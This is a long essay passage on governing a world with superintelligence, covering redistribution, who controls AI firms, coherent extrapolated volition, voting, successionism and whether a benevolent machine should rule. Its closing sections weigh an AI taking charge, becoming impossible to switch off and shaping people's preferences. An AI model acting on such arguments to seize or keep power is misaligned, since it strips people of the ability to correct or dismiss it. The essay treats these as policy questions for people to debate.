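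Owners can't move land abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources receive about 5 per cent of world income, which they think is too little to limit inequality. But 5 per cent of the output in the opening example is 50 units, more than the 40 needed to restore workers' income. A tax on land and resources could therefore prevent poverty in that example while leaving the owners of machines very rich.

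A public fund would give people a share in the companies themselves. If a fund owned a tenth of all capital in the opening example and paid out all its income, it would distribute 98 units a year. It would work best if it bought shares before their prices rose. One difficulty is that private companies, whose shares most people can't buy, now hold 19 per cent of American corporate capital, up from 8 per cent in 2000. Politicians can also cut the payments. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for it.

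A government can pay for universal payments from any tax, without first building up a fund, and can start or stop them equally quickly. Humm (2026), in *Building The New Equilibrium Economy*, asks what happens to a welfare state built on wage labour when work loses its central role. South Korea is an early example of the tension. It spends heavily to persuade people to have children, partly to keep its workforce from shrinking, yet it already has more than 1,000 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers.

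Redistribution could also affect human evolution. Trammell and Patel expect that, without it, the future will belong to the descendants of rich people who save patiently, however few children they have. If governments permanently limited inequality, the future might belong instead to the families with the most children. A payment for every child would strengthen that effect, even if the government only wanted to reduce poverty.

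O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed the windfall clause in 2020, a promise by a company to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. The promise costs almost nothing when a company makes it, because such profits are unlikely, so it needs less political support than a tax. Suppose a company agrees to give away 20 per cent of any profit above 1 per cent of world output. If world output is 120 trillion dollars and the company earns 2 trillion, it gives away 160 billion. That is about 20 dollars per person, so a clause would need a higher rate or a lower threshold to replace anyone's wages. The company might also spend its profits on expansion to stay below the threshold.

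Most of these remedies work country by country, but the leading AI companies are in very few countries. An American tax could make every American comfortable without helping anyone in Nigeria. Trammell and Patel think redistribution between countries would become more valuable than it is today, but they call the hope for it even more utopian.

Money also can't replace every kind of loss. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) argues that an economy with superintelligent systems may not satisfy the standard economic result that a government can redistribute wealth and leave the rest to markets. For example, he argues that the result may fail because some rights have no cash equivalent, or because an AI can change the preferences by which people judge whether they are well off. A citizen who receives a large monthly payment but has lost her vote can't buy it back, and without it she may be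 unable to protect the payment.

### Who is in control today

For now, company directors and a few large shareholders make most of the decisions about advanced AI. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can elect most of its board. The foundation and the trust are meant to let directors put the public interest ahead of profit, but directors' power has limits. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back within days, after almost all of the staff threatened to leave. The staff had that power because the company couldn't build its models without them. They would have less of it at a company whose AI did the research.

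Companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model not to help any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme power, even if Anthropic asks. Davidson and colleagues recommend something similar. But Anthropic can rewrite the document, and outsiders can't easily check whether models that a company uses only internally follow the same rules.

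The US government relies largely on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Each company is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. In November, Congress heard new demands for an outright ban on superintelligence.

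Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the European Union's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to withdraw it from the European market, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These powers apply to companies that want European customers, so they would do little to stop a company that kept its best model for itself.

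The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, with another exchange due by November. This could reduce the risk of a dangerous misunderstanding, but it doesn't commit either country to restraint. The accord, the European rules and the talks deal mainly with safety. They don't settle who will receive the income from AI, so company law and the stock market still determine ownership.

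James O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, thinks that talk of superintelligence helps keep decisions about AI in few hands. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025), he calls warnings about superintelligence "politics masked as predictions" when they come from people who are racing to build it. Leaders such as Altman and Musk present it as both inevitable and dangerous, which makes them seem indispensable as its guardians. He argues that this helps them attract huge investments and avoid regulation, and that it draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose every movement an algorithm monitors.

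A prediction can be useful to the person who makes it and still be true. Some of the strongest warnings come from people who want to stop the companies, such as Yudkowsky and Soares. O'Sullivan's criticism works better against the claim that superintelligence is inevitable than against the claim that it is dangerous. Jedlička points out that a false rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. Belief that superintelligence is inevitable could fulfil itself in a similar way, by leading investors to fund it and governments to race for it, and by discouraging workers from bargaining over its ownership while they still can.

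## Who should decide what such a future allows

Even if everyone owned an equal share of the machines, people would still disagree about what anyone may do with them. More wealth would not settle the following three disagreements.

*How many children or copied minds may people make?* Each new mind has a claim on land and energy, and minds that copy themselves freely can outgrow any economy. They can also outvote everyone else. Suppose a city with a million human voters gives AIs the vote, and a company there starts with 1,000 copies of an AI and doubles the number every month. The copies are a majority after ten months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises this objection to the rule "one AI instance, one vote".

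*Which changes to human nature are permitted?* Parents may one day be able to choose their children's beliefs as well as their genes. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a religious believer who alters his own brain so that he can hardly change his mind, and then does the same to his children. He might call this religious freedom, but it would take away his children's freedom to choose their own beliefs.

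*Who may use dangerous technology?* Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn warn in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020) that a superintelligence could make it possible to invent a "doomsday device" that is cheap and easy to build. If people were free to build it, one person could kill everyone else.

### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed letting a superintelligence work out what humanity would want. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would grant his request without giving him the diamond he wanted. Yudkowsky uses the term "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew better.

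The superintelligence would model living people and predict what they would want if they:

- knew more;
- thought faster;
- were more like the people they wish they were;
- had "grown up farther together", learning from and arguing with one another.

To explain the third change, Yudkowsky imagines a man named Fred who decides to kill Steve. Fred says he is protecting Steve's other victims, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. If Fred became the person he wants to be, the plan would horrify him, so the murder is not part of his volition.

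The machine would then act where people's predicted wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* suggests that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, even if they agreed on little else. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. The minority would win by 80 to 60 if each strong preference counted eight times as much as a weak one, but lose by 50 to 60 if it counted five times as much. The result can therefore depend on how one person's feelings are compared with another's, and Yudkowsky gives no scale for doing this.

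Where people's wishes do not converge, the machine would leave options open and wait for people to decide. It would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, that is a reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes but not to make everyone eat them. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the machine should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

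Yudkowsky changed his mind about some of these rules while writing the essay. He thought that strictly requiring compromise could trap people in a bad initial procedure. He wanted the machine to first work out what procedure people would choose, which might be a legislature, a constitution or no AI at all.

The main difficulty is that people's improved wishes might still be cruel. Yudkowsky considers a world where only 20 per cent of people care about kindness. The rest might let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, since the majority would lose nothing by it. He calls this "a real possibility", but rejects a bill of rights to prevent it because he expects he would get at least three rights in ten wrong. He suggests that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But this veto could block moral progress as easily as disaster.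 A judge from 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have refused it out of disgust at marriages between black and white people.

The method works best for dangerous technology, since almost nobody wants to die and a ban needs less agreement than a positive plan. It works less well for copied minds. If people's wishes diverge and the machine leaves the matter open, whoever copies fastest will decide the outcome. On questions of human nature, the method may be circular. A person who wishes to be more devout and one who wishes to be more sceptical would each become more like their ideal, and they might end up further apart than they began.

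### Waiting before choices that nobody can undo

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill propose a "long reflection" in which people themselves would work out what kind of future would be best. Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction, then put off irreversible choices, perhaps for centuries, while people debated it.

About 60 million people die each year, so if a superintelligence could greatly extend people's lives, a ten-year delay would deny about 600 million people that chance. Bostrom and colleagues therefore include among their aims progress that comes soon enough for people now alive. Supporters of a long reflection can answer that the pause need not cover medicine. But someone would then have to decide which medicines changed human nature irreversibly, which is one of the questions the reflection was supposed to settle.

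Hanson objects that only a very strong world government could hold everyone back for so long. Its officials and the thinkers they favoured might also find the arrangement comfortable and never declare the reflection finished.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill makes the more modest proposal that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones five years later, and brought those into force four years after that. MacAskill thinks other countries joined the United States more readily because the first terms were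 temporary.

He also suggests measuring how long a law lasts by the amount of computation done, since calendar time may be misleading when machines do most of the thinking. For AIs that think 100 times as fast as people, 20 years under a law would be 2,000 years of experience.

MacAskill wants any new space treaty to require international consent before anyone sends a probe out of the solar system at close to the speed of light. Such a probe is almost impossible to catch, and its makers could go on to fill other star systems with whatever minds they liked. Without an agreement, he expects the rule to be "seizers keepers". Governments might accept such a requirement now, while few of them expect to make the journey.

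A temporary law does the most good when its expiry leaves people no worse off. A temporary ban on making children's beliefs unchangeable is a good example. A later generation could lift the ban, but a generation raised with unchangeable beliefs might never want to restore it. A ban on doomsday devices should not lapse because delegates can't agree on when to meet next. A licence to copy minds could expire, but the copies would still exist, and if they could vote, they could renew it.

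### What can be left to a superintelligence

One argument for building an aligned superintelligence first is that it could then deal with other problems, and that if it turned out to be misaligned, no other preparation would have mattered. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this argument. For example, people who search for new drugs by hand today may achieve little if AI is about to do it far faster.

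But some problems will arrive before there is a superintelligence to help solve them. For example, a small group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country. Nobody could then ask a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the group would control that superintelligence.

Some opportunities will also disappear. The United States and China could agree now that whichever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a country may prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's resources to a 20 per cent chance of controlling them all. Suppose the value of resources rises with the square root of a country's share:

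value of a guaranteed 20% = √20 ≈ 4.5

value of a 20% chance of 100% = 0.2 × √100 = 2

The guarantee is worth more than twice as much. But once a country has won, keeping everything is worth 10 to it and sharing is worth less, so it has no selfish reason to sign.

MacAskill and Moorhouse would leave most work on preference-shaping technology until later because they expect the technology to arrive late, though they want a few people to build expertise. They would prepare now for highly destructive technology, which may come before a superintelligence can help. They would also start work now on the rights of digital minds. MacAskill expects companies to train AIs not to ask for rights, and people who profit from owning AIs may get used to doing so.

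A superintelligence's advice would also depend on its character. If a politician asked how to win an election, one system might help mislead voters and another might refuse. Even an honest adviser could not answer every question from facts alone. It could calculate how many minds the Sun's energy would support at each standard of living, but not which combination of population and living standard people ought to prefer, unless there are moral truths for it to find. If it claimed to have found some, people might be unable to check. Forethought nevertheless thinks society is more likely to rely too little on AI advice than too much.

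### Votes and citizens' assemblies

People already know how to use parliaments and referendums, but the voting method can change the result. Suppose 40 per cent of voters want unlimited copying of minds, 35 per cent want a strict limit and 25 per cent want a loose one. If each person votes for one option, unlimited copying wins, although 60 per cent want a limit. Approval voting lets people mark every option they can accept. If those who want a strict limit also accept a loose one, the loose limit wins with 60 per cent. Forethought notes that researchers have recommended better voting methods for decades, but major institutions have hardly adopted them because changing the method changes who has power.

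Voters also know little about most issues. A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot who hear experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. In 2016 and 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens considered the country's constitutional ban on abortion and recommended a much more liberal law. Voters removed the ban in 2018 by about two to one.

An assembly chosen by lottery is likely to reflect the majority view if opinion is lopsided. If 60 per cent of the whole population would support a proposal after hearing the evidence, a random assembly of 99 people has about a 98 per cent chance of producing a majority for it. If 52 per cent would, the chance is only about 65 per cent. A close vote in one assembly is therefore a poor reason for an irreversible decision. Whoever picks the experts and writes the question can also influence the result.

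Assemblies look most useful for deciding which changes to human nature to allow, because ordinary people have relevant experience of illness, parenthood and disability. Dangerous technology is harder for them to decide on, since one country's vote does not bind another, and some of the evidence may be too dangerous to show to assembly members. If minds can be copied, people must first decide who counts as a citizen. A human electorate might treat digital minds as property, but if every copy could vote, human voters might soon have no influence. One compromise would be to give all the copies of one mind a fixed number of votes between them, though copies that had lived apart for years might disagree as much as human siblings do.

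### Separate communities under a minimal common law

People who can't agree might live apart. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described a framework in which people form communities with very different rules, and anyone may leave for another that will take them. One community could edit its children's genes while its neighbour banned the practice. With abundant energy and housing, moving might cost much less than it does today.

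Yudkowsky imagines something similar as a pleasant place to live. A superintelligence would maintain background rules that worked like laws of nature, few enough for people to learn them all, and wouldn't try to optimise everyone's life.

But the right to leave a community does little for people who cannot want to leave, such as the believer's children, whose father has made sure that they never will. Nozick recognised that children are a difficulty for his framework and thought they must learn what other communities offer. A common law would therefore have to limit what parents may do to their children's minds, and some parents would see this as an attack on their way of life.

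Copied minds and dangerous technology don't stay inside borders either. A community with no limit on copying could come to outnumber all its neighbours and need their land, while a single laboratory could kill people everywhere. The common law would need a limit on copying, inspections of laboratories and an authority strong enough to enforce both. That would still be less government than most people live under today, but it would leave much of the disagreement about population size and weapons unresolved. Separate communities would work better for customs, religion, work and most medical choices by adults.

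### Criteria that people with different values can share

Bostrom and colleagues look for reasons to change policy that apply across a wide range of moral and political views, rather than recommending one procedure. A socialist and a libertarian will disagree about how much weight governments should give to economic equality now, but both might have reason to increase that weight if a superintelligence existed. If X is the weight a person gives to equality today, the aim is to find a simple function f such that f(X) is the weight that person should give it in the new circumstances. Bostrom and colleagues call this a "vector field" approach because it shows a direction of change from many starting points.

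The criteria fall under four headings: efficiency, allocation, population and process. Efficiency includes using the new technology's potential, avoiding destruction by AI, preventing catastrophic failures of coordination and reducing turbulence. On this basis, almost anyone has more reason than before to want controls on doomsday devices. The criteria also support international standards for digital workers, because a country that acted alone to protect them might lose business to countries that exploited them.

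The criteria can conflict, however. Bostrom and colleagues suggest it may be worth favouring paths on which somebody gains a decisive advantage and could use it to stabilise the world in an emergency. Forethought wants to stop any single country from becoming dominant, even a democratic one, because governments may turn autocratic once they no longer need human workers or soldiers. People who mainly fear tyranny will not accept the risk of such dominance, though people who mainly fear doomsday devices may. The criteria are less useful for deciding how human nature may be changed. Bostrom and colleagues count refinements to "almost any aspect of being that we choose to cultivate" as an opportunity, which leaves open whether parents may choose them for their children.

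### Should AI take humanity's place?

All these proposals assume that humans should have a say in what comes next, but some people in the technology industry doubt that humans need to be part of it. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor" to humankind, a phrase the AI entrepreneur Daniel Faggella also uses. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* includes the physicist Max Tegmark's account of a 2015 birthday party for Musk, where Google's co-founder Larry Page argued that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier says few people hold such views, but those who do have great influence.

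There is a serious argument for this view. If joy, understanding and love are valuable, they should be just as valuable in a mind made of silicon, and AI might have far more of them than humans can. Species don't last forever, and most parents don't mind that their children will outlive them. People are also glad that earlier apes evolved into humans, although the apes had no say in it.

The argument depends on what the successors would be like. *Should The Future Be Human?* suggests that they would be easier to accept if they were conscious, were clearly distinct individuals, and had art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Nobody knows how to test a machine for consciousness. If people handed the world to machines that only appeared to enjoy it, they would create the kind of society Bostrom feared, rich but without any conscious beings.

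The blog post *why i am not a successionist* accepts that a worthy AI successor would be worth building if human extinction were nearly inevitable. Otherwise it favors a future in which people's actual descendants spread to other planets, even if that happens more slowly and produces less total welfare. This preference rests partly on loyalty to one's own species, which some philosophers consider a prejudice. But parents who love their own children more than cleverer strangers do not seem to be making a mistake.

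Even someone who cares only about total welfare has good reason to wait before expanding into space. If Greenblatt's estimate of the loss from each month of delay is right, a century's delay would lose at most about a millionth of the resources within reach. In that time people could learn a great deal about whether machines are conscious. The case for haste is therefore strong only if humanity is likely to destroy itself while it waits, and AI is one of the main dangers.

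Someone also has to decide on replacement. People who volunteer to become digital minds or choose to have no children decide for themselves, but a company that replaced everyone would be deciding for eight billion people. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who spoke at the symposium, said AI could instead remain "just a tool for us".

### What the public has said

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and there is "strong public buy-in". The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

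The institute also surveyed 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation. The group that paid for the survey also campaigns for the ban, and the 64 per cent includes both people who would accept superintelligence one day and people who never would. But the survey's wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

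In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. About two-thirds thought AI should play no part in judging whether two people could fall in love, which suggests that few would welcome its help in steering human evolution.

These answers are about building and using AI, so they offer little guidance on how many minds to copy or which edits to allow. They also come from one country. In the gene-editing survey described earlier, support for raising intelligence was far higher in India than in any other country, so a worldwide vote might go against what most Americans want. The statement doesn't specify whose agreement would count as public buy-in or how to measure it.

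### Could a kind machine be an acceptable ruler?

A superintelligence that took charge and cared about people would take no bribes, start no wars and never tire of reading complaints. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, so if it banned human drivers and its own cars were ten times as safe, it would save about a million lives a year. Many people value democracy largely because it tends to produce better lives than dictatorship. If a machine produced much better lives than either, someone who judges governments only by their results would have to prefer the machine.

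Such a ruler might find it hard to know where to stop, because mountaineering, alcohol and unhappy marriages also hurt people. Yudkowsky mentions *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots protect people from all harm without regard for their liberty. A wiser machine would count freedom as part of a good life and let people climb mountains. It might even let Fred open the wrong box so that he learns to choose more carefully.

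*Autonomy.* A machine that grants freedom can also take it away. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still not free, because the master could interfere at any moment. People under a benevolent machine would be in the same position, even if it never intervened. This may not bother someone who values freedom only for the choices it allows, but it will bother someone who values being nobody's subject.

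A superintelligence could ask people for permission to rule, but their agreement would mean little if the superintelligence could change what they want. They might rate its rule highly because it had taught them to be satisfied. A vote before it took power, with full information and a real alternative, would be much better evidence of consent. Even then, the losing side would have no other world to move to, and people born later would never have had a vote.

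A superintelligence could lock in the moral errors of its time. People once considered slavery normal, and a machine that served the values of 1700 might still be enforcing it. Perhaps some of today's ordinary practices are just as wrong. If each generation had a 5 per cent chance of discovering a serious moral error in the machine's rules, the chance of at least one such discovery in 20 generations would be 64 per cent. If nobody could correct the machine, it would go on repeating the error. Yudkowsky hoped to avoid this by having the machine anticipate what future generations would regret, and by moving gradually to direct voting as people became wise enough, although the machine would judge when they were.

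Giving people the power to dismiss the machine would answer much of this, but it would also weaken the welfare case. If a simple majority could switch it off, it could not protect a minority that the majority hated. If only a small committee could switch it off, whoever captured the committee would control the machine. A fixed term of 19 years, as Jefferson proposed for laws, would help only if the machine gave up power when it lost the vote.

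Even perfect government might leave people with nothing important to do. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a "solved world" where technology can do practically everything better than people can. Activities outside paid work could lose their purpose too. People now go to the gym to get fit, but a pill might do that. They might hesitate to teach their own children if a machine would do it more patiently and with better results. Keynes's fear of a general nervous breakdown would then apply to leisure as well as work.

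Bostrom thinks life in such a world could still be very good. People could enjoy intense pleasure and rich experiences, and do things for their own sake. They could also invent purposes, as golfers do when they decide to get a ball into a hole using only clubs. Not every purpose would have to be invented. If a friend wants you to sing at her wedding, a machine with a better voice can't do it for you, because she wants you to be the one singing. Customs and promises could also give people many reasons to do things themselves.

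Politics is harder to preserve in this way. If citizens debated and voted on everything while the machine quietly repaired their mistakes, they would not really be governing themselves. For their decisions to have real consequences, the machine would have to let some turn out badly. It might let a town build an ugly theatre or run a bad school, and step in only if the town started to build a weapon that could destroy humanity.

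A machine whose only power was to stop such devices would take little away from most people, and many might accept it, though it would have to watch every laboratory in the world. A machine could also enforce a limit on the number of copied minds, as long as people set that limit by vote rather than leaving it to the machine. Control over human nature is the most dangerous power to give a machine, because if it could decide what future people were like, it could ensure that none of them ever wanted to take that power back.
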